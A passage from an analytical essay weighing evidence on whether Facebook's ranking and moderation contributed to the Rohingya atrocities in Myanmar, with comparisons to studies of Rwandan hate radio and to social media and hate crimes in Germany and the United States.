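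Amnesty made the strongest claim about ranking, but its report uses "contributed" in a special sense, drawn from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and related OECD guidance. Under the OECD guidance, a company contributes to a harm if it causes another party to do it, makes it easier for them to do it, or gives them an incentive to. John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, listed three factors for deciding whether a company has contributed: how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm; whether it should have known about the harm; and how well it tried to limit the damage. The first factor is about causation, and the other two are about fault.

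Amnesty also treats the spread of dehumanizing posts as a harm in itself, because it violated the Rohingya's right to live free from discrimination. To establish that harm, Amnesty only has to show that Facebook helped the posts reach people. The claim about killings and expulsions requires evidence for every step in the causal chain.

### Hateful posts, their audience and the warnings

Facebook in Myanmar clearly carried a great deal of hatred. The Mission documented more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya, and called them a small sample. One post that Reuters collected had been online since 2013 and urged people to fight Muslims as Hitler had fought the Jews.

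Such collections can't show what share of the average feed was hateful, because the researchers went looking for hateful posts. The same is true of recent monitoring, such as Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), which identified 612 posts on three platforms over a year. Schissler criticizes researchers for looking almost only at content that attacks the victims. He cites work on "hate bait," posts that lead people to associate the Rohingya with hatred and danger but are not themselves hate speech, so a count of slurs would miss them.

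There is good evidence about the audiences for some individual posts, but poor evidence for the country as a whole. A well-known meteorologist with more than 1.5 million followers called on the people of Myanmar to unite against a common enemy. By August 2018 this post had 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and some comments called for the Rohingya's eradication. The official page of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had more than 1.3 million followers by the end of 2017. These were large audiences for Myanmar, but reactions and shares don't measure how many people saw a post, and the August 2018 totals may include people who reacted long after the attacks. Only Facebook could have supplied better figures, and the Mission regretted that the company was unable to provide data on the spread of hate speech there.

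Amnesty International's report is most detailed on the warnings Facebook received. In November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung, from a Myanmar digital rights group, raised hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy. Schissler gave a presentation at the company's headquarters in March 2015. When an employee asked him over lunch whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, he said it was a real possibility. Two months later, David Madden, the founder of a technology hub in Myanmar, told Facebook staff that the platform risked playing the role that radio had played in Rwanda. He repeated the warning in January 2017.

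Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar in mid-2014. In June 2017 a visiting Facebook employee told Victoire Rio, who worked at Madden's hub, that reviews of reported posts took six hours on average. Rio and her colleagues tested this and found that most posts waited more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all. In another case, people called for the murder of a human rights defender they accused of helping the Mission. The Mission reported the original post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the Mission went through a personal contact at the company.

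This is strong evidence for the claim about moderation, because it shows that the danger was foreseeable and that Facebook's reviews took longer than the company said they should. A researcher could use the gap between six and 48 hours to define a baseline. Nobody has estimated how many fewer people would have seen the posts, or how many fewer would have died, if reviews had taken six hours.

### Evidence that ranking spread the posts

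Much less of the evidence concerns ranking, and most of it comes from people observing the system from outside. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share," which users could post under hateful content. Schissler later told two journalists that the algorithm had counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so had shown it to more people. This fits what is known about engagement-based ranking, and the episode has the advantage of predating 2017. But Schissler inferred the effect from what he and other activists saw, and nobody published a measurement of it.

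An aid worker who lived in Myanmar until 2019 told Amnesty International that in 2017 the comments with the most reactions appeared first, and that nobody calling for calm was visible in the feed. This account is one person's memory of one feed, recalled five years later. Rio found that pages apparently belonging to the networks of the military and of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organization, used clickbait headlines, asked for likes and shares, and tagged many accounts at once. The people running these pages evidently believed they could get the software to promote their posts, but it is unknown whether they gained much from these tactics.

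Rio also studied Instant Articles, a program that let publishers earn advertising money from stories people read inside Facebook. In 2015, before the program reached Myanmar, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there were legitimate media. That number fell to two by 2017 and zero by 2018. She says many of the clickbait sites that replaced them spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques. The timing suggests the payments contributed to this change, but millions of new users joined in the same years, and their tastes may have differed from those of the few who were online in 2015. The payments were also separate from the ranking rule, although they made high engagement more profitable.

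Facebook's internal documents contain more detail about the software but little about Myanmar before the attacks. In a 2016 presentation on political groups in Germany, Facebook researchers said the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. In December 2019 an employee wrote that Facebook had experimented with removing the models that predict what a user will share, and that measures of misinformation and hate had improved. A claim about ranking needs this kind of comparison, but the experiments were recent in 2019 and the employee did not connect them with Myanmar. The employee also asked what happens when virality comes to places where people already believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know."

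### The video that spread through "chaining"

After someone flagged a video by Wirathu to a team at Facebook as a breach of the rules, the team found that over 70% of its views had come from chaining, the feature that automatically plays a suggested video when another ends. Fortune (2022) pointed out that these viewers had not searched for the video. An employee quoted in the document concluded that "we are actively recommending divisive and inciting content."

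The figure allows a rough estimate of amplification. Of every 1,000 views, more than 700 came through chaining and fewer than 300 came by other routes. If the other views would have happened without chaining and the chained ones would not, chaining multiplied the video's audience by more than 3.3. The true factor could be lower, because some viewers would have found the video by themselves, or higher, because some who saw it through chaining may have shared it with friends.

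According to Amnesty International, the same document puts chaining's share of the time people in Myanmar spent watching video at 40% in one place and 53% in another. Time and views are different measures, but chaining was clearly a normal way to find videos there. The recommender seems to have brought the Wirathu video a somewhat larger share of its audience than usual. But the more than threefold amplification would partly reflect what chaining did for videos in general, so it does not mean that the software favored Wirathu over harmless videos.

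The document, "Video Time Spent in Myanmar," is dated November 12, 2020, and the team received the complaint about the video sometime that year. The figure therefore describes Facebook about three years after the clearance operations, and there are several reasons not to apply it to 2017.

Before Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, people could see his posts by following his page. After the ban they could not, which would tend to raise the share of views that came from recommendations. Video may also have mattered less in 2017, since many people in Myanmar had only recently come online, and a free version of Facebook launched there in 2016 was text-only. Facebook also changed its software between 2017 and 2020, including by overhauling its ranking formula in 2018. Even if chaining worked identically in both years, the share for one video in 2020 would be weak evidence about the thousands of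 posts that circulated in 2017, many of them text and photographs.

The document shows that a Facebook recommender could be the main route to a hateful video in Myanmar, even after the company had banned the video's author and promised to do more. That makes it somewhat more plausible that recommendations mattered in 2017, but doesn't indicate how much. The document also shows that Facebook could have intervened. The company responded to the finding by turning off chaining in Myanmar as an emergency measure, and Amnesty International found no sign that it had taken any comparable step before the 2017 attacks. Company records of how much people watched such videos before and after Facebook turned chaining off would give a better estimate of amplification than the 70% figure, and records from 2017 would be more useful still.

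### From posts to attacks

The evidence that posts moved people to act is strongest for small riots. In Mandalay in 2014, the rumor, Wirathu's call and the violence followed one another within days, and the rumor was false, so the mob was not reacting to a real crime. Facebook posts were therefore a likely cause of the riot. Whether ranking was also a cause is unclear, because Wirathu was already famous and his followers could have passed the rumor on themselves.

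In September 2017, while the army was attacking villages in Rakhine State, two chain messages circulated elsewhere in Myanmar. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and the other warned Muslims about Buddhists. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in the towns of Magway and Taungdwingyi. In a later letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, activists said the messages had led to at least three violent incidents. This is some of the clearest evidence against the platform, but people forwarded the messages to one another through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that the platform contributed to violence than that the feed's ranking did.

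The evidence linking Facebook to the clearance operations themselves is much thinner. Researcher Raymond Serrato examined 15,000 posts from a group with 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions rose by 200% on August 24 and 25, 2017. ARSA attacked early on August 25, and the army began its response within hours, so the increase may show only that nationalists were reacting to the same events as the army. Soldiers also posted hateful messages. On August 26, one infantryman wrote to his 5,000 followers about the danger of "Muslim dogs." He clearly held such views, but he could have learned them in the barracks or at home rather than on Facebook.

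Rohingya refugees have described a longer process. A schoolteacher told Amnesty International that his neighbors' minds changed when religious leaders and the government began spreading hate speech on Facebook. All the refugees Amnesty interviewed said relations declined sharply from 2012 onward, and most of the Rohingya and Rakhine people the Mission interviewed also remembered good relations before that year. This testimony is valuable evidence of when attitudes changed. Facebook may have deepened the hostility later, but it is unlikely to have started it, because in 2012 most people in Myanmar still could not afford a SIM card and hardly anyone was online.

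Rio, one of Facebook's best-informed critics, concedes that it is hard to tie what happened in northern Rakhine to individual posts. She argues instead that years of campaigning on Facebook by the military and Ma Ba Tha created an environment that enabled the violence, and cites the public's overwhelming support for the army as evidence. That support was real, but people also heard the army's account from state media, officials and monks. Public support also could have affected the violence only if the army would have held back without it.

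None of this research examined what the attackers had seen. The Mission interviewed victims and eyewitnesses, and Amnesty interviewed refugees, activists and experts. To test whether ranking moved people to violence, an investigator would ask the soldiers and Rakhine villagers who took part what they had read before August 2017 and how it had reached them, and check their answers against Facebook's logs. The villagers are the more promising group, because soldiers were under orders. But online activity alone would not explain the villagers' involvement either. The Mission concluded that the army must have organized civilians in three townships, because they were equipped and given tasks in such a consistent way.

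## Would the Rohingya have been attacked without Facebook's ranking?

Nobody can compare Myanmar in 2017 with an otherwise identical country where Facebook ranked posts differently. Historians and political scientists often have to explain single events, and one method they use is process tracing. An investigator breaks a proposed explanation into steps, works out what evidence each step would have left if it had happened, and looks for that evidence.

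### Hoops and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave the method's two main tests their usual names in the 1990s. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. A murder suspect who was abroad on the night of the killing is innocent, but one who was in town may be innocent too, because thousands of other people were there. A *smoking gun test* checks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. A suspect seen standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty. But witnesses rarely see a murderer like that, so the lack of such a sighting does little to clear a suspect.

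Suppose an investigator initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. In a hoop test, the evidence might have a 95% chance of existing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the claim's probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, while establishing that the evidence does not exist lowers it to 11%. In a smoking-gun test, the chances might be 20% and 1%. Finding the evidence then raises the claim's probability to 95%, while establishing that the evidence does not exist lowers it only to 45%.

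Outside researchers have not seen Facebook's logs from Myanmar in 2017, and the main investigations did not ask the attackers what they had read. The lack of direct evidence that ranking contributed to the attacks is therefore only weak evidence that it made no difference.

The claim that ranking caused the attacks requires at least three things to be true. Before August 2017, the software must have shown hostile posts to more people than another ranking rule would have. Those people must have included someone who could affect the army's operations, such as a commander, a soldier, a villager who joined in, or a member of the public whose objections might have helped restrain the army. And that person must have acted differently because of the posts. There is indirect evidence for the first condition and very little for the other two.

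### The skeptical case

The clearest case against blaming Facebook is *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* (2018), which the Washington think tank New America published a month after the UN investigators' remark about a "determining role."

The army planned and carried out the 2017 attacks on the Rohingya as a military campaign. Some local Buddhists took part, but they did not direct it. After Zuckerberg described how Facebook stopped "sensational messages" meant to set religious communities against each other, New America objected that his account made the attacks sound like a riot between neighbors.

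The army had also attacked the Rohingya long before Facebook existed. In 1978 a military campaign drove more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, and another in 1991–92 drove out nearly 250,000. Soldiers killed, tortured and raped people on a wide scale in both campaigns.

State and private media carried much the same abuse as Facebook. During the 2017 operations they often called the Rohingya "Bengali terrorists," and in 2016 the state-backed *Global New Light of Myanmar* printed a veiled reference to them as "detestable human fleas." New America concluded that hateful messages would have reached millions of people without Facebook, perhaps just as quickly. Anti-Rohingya views were already mainstream in Myanmar, whereas the worry in other countries is that Facebook brings fringe views into the mainstream.

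The worst atrocities happened far from most of the people posting on Facebook. In some of the areas attacked, Rohingya made up as much as 91% of the population, so there were few Buddhist neighbors for rumors to incite.

If all this is right, removing Facebook would have changed what people in Yangon read and wrote, but not what soldiers did in Rakhine State. The weakest premise is about speed, because New America gave no evidence that newspapers and television would have spread the abuse as quickly. Those outlets also could not have hidden the army's role the way Facebook pages did. Readers of a state newspaper know who publishes it, whereas the army's covert pages looked like celebrity fan pages.

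New America accepted that posts on Facebook had made the public more willing to excuse the operations and even praise them. Its skeptical conclusion therefore depends on its claim that the army acted "outside the constraints of public opinion." If the army needed public support, then by New America's own account Facebook helped provide it.

### Did the army need the public?

Public opinion probably mattered more in 2017 than in the earlier expulsions. The military dominated the government in 1978 and 1991, but by 2017 it shared power with Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government, which might have objected if voters had. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that the crackdown caused little outcry in Myanmar. But we would expect little outcry whether Facebook had turned people against the Rohingya or people had despised them all along.

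The army's own conduct is more informative, and it suggests that the generals thought public opinion mattered. The army kept hundreds of people working on a covert Facebook campaign for about five years, which became public six months after New America's article. According to *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, military intelligence also spread rumors on Facebook telling both Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack. These seem to be the chain messages that preceded the mob attacks in Magway and Taungdwingyi.

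The generals might have gone ahead with the operations even without public support. They might have wanted a frightened public for other reasons, such as competing with Suu Kyi's party. In 2021 the same commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, overthrew her government and held on to power despite enormous protests. An army willing to do that would probably have gone ahead in Rakhine State even if some Buddhist voters objected, although the generals may have been more cautious in 2017.

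A campaign may also need recruits and civilian helpers. Facebook reached most of the country only a few years before the attacks, so many of the soldiers had probably enlisted before it could have influenced them. Facebook more plausibly contributed by influencing civilians, since local people did join in. But violence had also broken out in 2012, when hardly anyone in Rakhine State was online, and in 2017 the army seems to have organized its civilian helpers itself. It could probably have found them without Facebook.

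Facebook may also have made the expulsion larger, even if the army would have attacked without it. The 2017 operations drove out almost 725,000 people, about three times as many as in 1991–92, so the earlier expulsions do not show that this one would have been as large without Facebook. If the army would have expelled 600,000 people anyway, Facebook would account for the other 125,000, an attributable fraction of 17%.

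Nobody knows how many Rohingya would have fled without Facebook's ranking. We can't infer the number from 1991, because the size of the Rohingya population, the government and the armed opposition had all changed by 2017. Facebook was already dominant during the October 2016 operations, yet 87,000 people fled, about an eighth as many as in 2017. Something other than Facebook's presence must explain most of the difference between those two campaigns, and it may also explain much of the difference between 1991 and 2017.

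### How the majority policed itself

The arguments so far mostly assume that Facebook mattered because it changed what people thought of the Rohingya. In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Genocide Research*, Schissler argued that this assumption has made research too narrow. He thinks posts attacking the victims warrant action whether or not they cause violence, but that explaining the violence also requires studying how members of the majority treated one another.

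Schissler borrows the idea of "in-group policing" from genocide studies. People who organize a genocide construct an image of the victims and of the group that is supposed to support the genocide, and others then punish members of that group who fall short of its image. He argues that Facebook changed how Buddhists in Myanmar policed each other. His evidence is public material, which he reinterprets, and what he observed while working in Myanmar in the five years before the attacks.

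Without Facebook, a Buddhist woman who kept shopping at a Muslim grocery during a boycott might face disapproval from a few neighbors. On Facebook, one of them could post her name and photograph, and hundreds of strangers could call her a traitor. That could make her stop going and teach her friends not to defend Muslims in public, even if none of the posts mentioned the Rohingya.

This account withstands two of the skeptics' points. The threats work on the minority who were not already prejudiced, even though most people were. And newspapers, which printed the same abuse, can't easily threaten thousands of ordinary readers by name. The account fits well with the online calls for the murder of a human rights defender accused of helping the UN investigators, and with the aid worker's memory of a feed in which nobody seemed to be calling for calm.

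But a few cases cannot show how common the threats were, or whether they were worse than the gossip and intimidation that came before. The account also has the same gap as the argument about consent, because silencing Buddhists in Yangon would have affected the operations only if their objections might have restrained the army. And it supports a claim about the platform more than one about ranking, since Facebook notifies the woman when someone tags her in a threat, however it orders the feed. Ranking would matter mainly by putting the angriest comments first, which could make people who disagreed believe they were alone.

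The table lists evidence that would help decide between these accounts.

| Account | Evidence it needs to survive | Evidence that would be very surprising unless it were true | Present state of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army would have attacked anyway | The army had the means and the will to expel the Rohingya without Facebook | Plans for the whole expulsion from before Facebook was widespread | It passes the first test: there were two earlier expulsions, and the 2017 campaign began within hours |
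| Ranking helped win consent or helpers | Ranking gave hostile posts a larger audience before August 2017 | Commanders citing support online as a reason to go ahead, or attackers repeating a false story that they saw only through recommendations | Plausible from what is known of the software, but no measurements from 2017 |
| Facebook helped the majority silence dissent | Threats against Buddhists who defended Muslims, and people who kept quiet out of fear | Critics falling silent in one town after another as each came online | Individual threats and firsthand observation, but no counts over time |

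Interviews could show whether Buddhists who said nothing in 2017 privately opposed the operations but were afraid to say so, which would support Schissler, or approved of them, which would support New America. However, their memories of what they thought in 2017 may have changed since the coup.

### The genocide judgment

On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The Gambia had brought the case in 2019. No international court had previously held a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Amos's *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026). The judges required "fully conclusive" evidence, a standard that the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers practically the same as proof beyond a reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change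 its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has sixteen paragraphs of factual findings on hate speech, half of which concern what the judges call the "Facebook military network." In a social media post on the day of the judgment, Staschen (2026) counted 37 mentions of Facebook and quoted the finding that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya through the Facebook military network." He took this to show that Facebook had a central role in the genocide.

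The finding is about what the military did with Facebook. When the judges considered whether Myanmar had intended to destroy the Rohingya, they listed hate speech, along with discriminatory laws and earlier military operations, as part of the context from which they could infer that intent. Hatred in an army's posts can be good evidence of what the army wanted even if the posts changed nobody's behavior, just as a murderer's diary can prove a motive without having caused the murder. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) summarized the court as holding that hate speech "contributed" to the genocidal acts, which blurs the difference between evidence of intent and a cause of the killing.

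The Gambia also accused Myanmar of directly and publicly inciting genocide. At a hearing in January, The Gambia's lawyer Jessica Jones cited a Facebook video from August 2017 in which, she said, a soldier clearly encouraged genocidal violence (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears*). *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unsigned guide, reports that the judges rejected the incitement claim by 14 votes to one. Incitement to genocide is illegal whether or not anyone acts on it, so a court can reject the charge without deciding that the speech had no effect.

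The rest of the judgment strengthens the skeptics' first premise. Milanovic notes that most of the victims were already in the military's power when soldiers killed them, so they did not die in fighting. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed grave abuses. They disagreed about the army's purpose, which they thought might have been to expel or collectively punish the Rohingya rather than destroy them. But the majority also held that Myanmar breached its duty to prevent genocide by failing to restrain the civilians who took part alongside its soldiers. Civilian participation was therefore substantial enough to matter legally, and it remains the most likely way for posts to have affected the violence directly.

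The case concerned Myanmar's responsibility, and Meta was not a party. No heading in the judgment is about Facebook's ranking or moderation, and the judges could reach their verdict without deciding whether different software would have saved anyone. The existence of the military network also does not show that the network depended on ranking. Its operators timed posts for the hours when most people were online, which works particularly well in a chronological feed.

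### The same algorithm elsewhere

People who doubt the case against Facebook often point out that it also ranked posts by predicted engagement in Denmark and Costa Rica, and neither country had a genocide. This is a good argument against the claim that ranking is enough by itself to produce mass violence. The chance that introducing such a feed will turn a peaceful country genocidal must be tiny.

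Ranking could have contributed to the harm in Myanmar even if the same software ran in other countries without mass violence, because its effect depends on local conditions. Under the NESS test, ranking only has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. In Myanmar, the other conditions might have included a brutal army, decades of persecution and very few moderators who could read Burmese. The software was also not really the same everywhere, since a formula that learns from its users' reactions will produce a different feed in a country where many people react eagerly to attacks on a minority.

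If ranking is dangerous only alongside an army like Myanmar's and a history like that of the Rohingya, the relevant comparison is with places that had both but no ranking. Myanmar itself was such a place in 1978 and 1991, and it still had mass expulsions.

One can also look at places that have Facebook and hatred of the Rohingya, but no army trying to remove them. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes several. In October 2026, attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two Facebook clips appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight. Police believe the clips triggered the attack, and one of the men shown said someone had misused his photograph to make the clips. In December 2023, hundreds of young people stormed a shelter in Banda Aceh, Indonesia, and forced 137 refugees onto trucks. The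 UN refugee agency blamed a coordinated online campaign.

These attacks suggest that online hatred can help start mob violence against the Rohingya in countries with very different histories. They were also thousands of times smaller than the 2017 expulsion, which fits the view that the army made mass expulsion possible. However, New Mandala's warning covered places where online hatred had already led to violence, but not places where similar posts had led to none. The campaigns also used AI-generated images and videos, so they are an imperfect guide to Facebook in 2017.

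A better comparison would keep the army and the history the same and vary only people's exposure to Facebook. Researchers could compare townships in Rakhine State that got mobile coverage at different times and see whether civilians joined the attacks more often where it came early. Such a study could detect an effect on villagers, but it could not show whether the generals would have ordered the campaign without Facebook, because they made one decision for the whole region and public opinion across the country might have influenced it.

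### A verdict on each claim

The army would probably have attacked the Rohingya in 2017 even if Facebook had shown posts in date order. It had expelled them twice without the platform, and a chronological feed would still have carried its commander's posts to more than a million followers. It is much less certain that the army would have driven out as many people or that as many civilians would have joined in. The evidence about the spread of hatred and about local riots is stronger, so they are judged separately in the table.

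| Claim | The spread of hatred and local riots | The army's 2017 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's presence was a cause | Very likely, most clearly in Mandalay in 2014 | Plausible as a contributing cause, through public support and fear of dissenting; probably not a but-for cause |
| Facebook's ranking was a cause | Likely for the spread of hatred, though nobody has measured how much; unproven for any particular riot | Possible as a contributing cause; probably not a but-for cause |
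| Facebook's failure to moderate was a cause | Very likely for the spread of hatred, since dangerous posts stayed up for days or weeks; plausible for some riots | The company was at fault, but better moderation alone would probably not have stopped the army |
| The people using Facebook were a cause | Yes: monks, other nationalists and the army's covert network wrote and spread the posts | The army's decision to attack was a but-for cause; how much its posts added is unknown |

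## Natural experiments on media and violence

If attacks on minorities are more common in towns where more people use Facebook, the platform might be causing attacks, or the towns might differ in some other way that explains them. A natural experiment is a study that treats an accident of geography, timing or technology as if it had assigned exposure at random. The accident might be a hill that blocks a radio signal, or a fault that takes a town offline for a day.

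A natural experiment is useful only if the accident it relies on changes people's exposure to the media and has no other connection with violence. Researchers can often check the first condition, but they mostly have to argue for the second. For example, a hill that blocks a radio signal can't be used to isolate the station's effect on violence if it also blocks the road that attackers would have taken.

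### Hills and hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government set out to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis in about three months. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had launched the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. David Madden cited RTLM as a precedent when he warned Facebook about Myanmar.

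Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used gaps in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. He compared villages within the same commune, a unit of local government, and adjusted for each village's altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. After these adjustments, reception depended mainly on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. Without them, comparing places with good and bad reception would have been misleading, because the main transmitter stood on a mountain in the northwest, and the north had fewer Tutsis to attack and was the first region that Tutsi rebels reached as they fought to end the genocide.

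To measure violence, he counted the people whom each village's *gacaca* court, a community court created after the genocide, had prosecuted. Across the country, about 77,000 people faced charges for organized violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for violence they committed as individuals. For 1,065 villages, he estimated an equation of this form:

*log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of the village with reception) + adjustments*

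The estimates of β were about 0.5, which means that full reception increased the number of participants in a village by 62% to 69%. The effect on the whole country was much smaller because the signal reached only about a fifth of the average village.

Reception had no significant link with the other village characteristics he could measure, which makes it less likely that villages behind hills were more peaceful for some other reason. He also found no effect for Radio Rwanda, the government station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme. An effect there would have suggested that access to any radio station led to more violence, or to more prosecutions afterward. He then used a household survey from 1999–2000, which did not depend on the courts. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, mainly sons, which fits a genocide in which the killers targeted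 males more often.

Reception in one village could also affect violence in nearby villages (interference), because militias traveled and listeners repeated what they had heard. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore estimated a second equation that included the share of people with reception in other villages within 10 kilometers. When that share was 18 percentage points higher, about 48% more people took part in militia violence. Reception farther away made no difference, and he found no spillover for violence by individuals.

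Combining these effects, he calculated that about 51,000 people, or 10% of all participants, would not have taken part without the station. About 22,000 of them were militia participants, 29% of the militia total. Reception in their own villages accounted for about 6,000 of the 22,000, and reception in neighboring villages accounted for the other 16,000. If he had ignored reception in neighboring villages, he would have attributed less than 8% of militia participation to RTLM.

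The spillover is also the least certain part of the estimate, because the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is only about a quarter of the central figure. Part of the spillover could come from errors in the software's predictions, since a village whose neighbors had good reception may have had a better signal than the software predicted. But Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a realistic size would produce only about a thirteenth of the spillover he found.

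The 10% is an attributable fraction for participants, not deaths. He also estimates about 50,000 deaths, but this figure assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption he calls speculative. His calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without the station, although the government might have found other ways to spread its message.

### The dispute over the radio estimate

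The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued against the popular view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He examined who could hear the station, what it broadcast and when, and drew on interviews with 210 perpetrators. Most said radio was not the main reason they had joined, and local leaders and groups of young men had recruited many of them in person. The most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. He did find that radio spurred on some hard-liners and helped coordinate local elites.

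These findings can be reconciled with a 10% effect. If the estimate is right, 90% of participants would have joined without the station, so most interviewees were correct to say that radio was not their reason. And someone whose neighbor recruited him might not know that the neighbor had been listening to RTLM.

Straus also argued that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence already surrounding them. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a comment on an early version of the radio study, pointed out that the study's method could not disprove this. All the villages shared the same war, government and militias, so comparing them shows what the signal added under those conditions. The comparison can't show what the station would have done in a peaceful country, or whether the genocide would have happened without it.

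Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that reception is a poor measure of listening. By Yanagizawa-Drott's measure, the signal reached only about 20% of the population, yet 34% of households owned a radio. Research in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to fields and markets, and most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told people what he had heard. People in villages with very different reception may therefore have heard much the same content.

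Random errors of this kind should make the station's effect look smaller than it was, so they would not explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found an effect. Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying, for instance if the shape of the local hills affected both the predicted signal and whether people lived in the valleys or higher up.

Danning also tested whether radio reception helped to predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. Given two villages, the model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time when it included reception and 64.5% of the time when it did not. This is only weak evidence against a modest effect, because a factor can have a real effect and still barely improve predictions. Seat belts save lives, for example, but knowing who wears one barely helps to predict who will die this year.

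Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton's *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024) is harder to reconcile. Using new data on RTLM's coverage and what they consider more accurate measures of participation, they found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. But they found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, and they suggest that the broadcasts helped form the critical mass needed to start the killing.

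If they are right, RTLM may have made many attacks happen sooner without changing how many people eventually joined in. The station would then have been a cause of those attacks, even if its attributable fraction for participation over the whole genocide was near zero. The widely known 10% figure depends on how researchers measure coverage and participation, and it is not settled.

### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

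The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over two years, according to *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018), a short summary from the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag. The summary says they took account of each area's wealth, far-right support, newspaper sales, number of refugees and history of hate crime.

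Their method measures how much attacks rise in weeks with far more anti-refugee posts on Facebook, and compares that rise between towns with more Facebook users and towns with fewer. If Facebook spreads the hostility, attacks should rise more in the towns with more users, and an outage should remove the extra rise. The invented numbers below illustrate this pattern.

| Anti-refugee posts that week | Attacks per 100 light-use towns | Attacks per 100 heavy-use towns | Difference |
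|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Many | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Many, but with an outage | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In this example, the heavy-use towns always have more attacks, perhaps because they have more young men. Attacks also rise everywhere in a week with many posts, perhaps because of something in the news. The estimated effect of Facebook is only the growth in the gap between the towns, from 1 to 3. This calculation is called difference-in-differences, and it assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without Facebook.

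That assumption could be wrong. Young men might react more strongly to bad news wherever they hear it, which would widen the gap in the same weeks. Outages help address this problem because they remove access to Facebook but not the young men or the news. Müller and Schwarz (2019) report in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* that the correlation between social media and hate crime disappeared during outages. The correlation was also weaker when other news distracted people, and it did not appear for posts unrelated to refugees. In their 2020 version, they also found that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, which they interpreted as consistent with echo chambers.

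This is some of the best evidence that a social media platform can increase violence, because any rival explanation has to account for both the rise in attacks and its disappearance during outages. But an outage cuts off everything on Facebook, including groups, private messages and the feed. The result would look the same if attackers read nothing hateful on Facebook and used it only to arrange where to meet. An outage lasting hours or days may also have postponed attacks rather than prevented them.

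### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States

Müller and Schwarz's study of Twitter relied on a historical accident. Many of the company's first users joined around the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas. Early users attract others, so a county where some of them lived could have more Twitter users years later than a similar county where none did. The festival connection serves as an instrument, something that changes exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure.

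Suppose that counties with these early users later had 20 more Twitter users per 1,000 residents than similar counties, and that their hate crimes rose by 1 more per million residents. If the festival affected hate crime only through Twitter, the effect of Twitter use is 1 divided by 20, or 0.05 extra hate crimes per million residents for each additional user per 1,000.

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) found that counties with higher Twitter use had a sizable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. To isolate Twitter's effect, the study uses counties' links to a technology festival where Twitter gained early users, but places that send people to such a festival probably differ from others in age, income and politics. Looking at the change after the primaries removes differences that stay constant, but these places might still have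 reacted differently to Donald Trump's campaign without Twitter.

They also found that Trump's tweets about Muslims predicted more hate crimes over the following days, more xenophobic tweets by his followers, and more mentions of Muslims on cable news. This evidence is weaker because Trump may have tweeted about Muslims in response to events that were already making people angry, and television may have carried some of the effect to people who never used Twitter. The tweets also came from one exceptionally prominent politician, whose followers had chosen to see them.

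### Places where hostility was already strong

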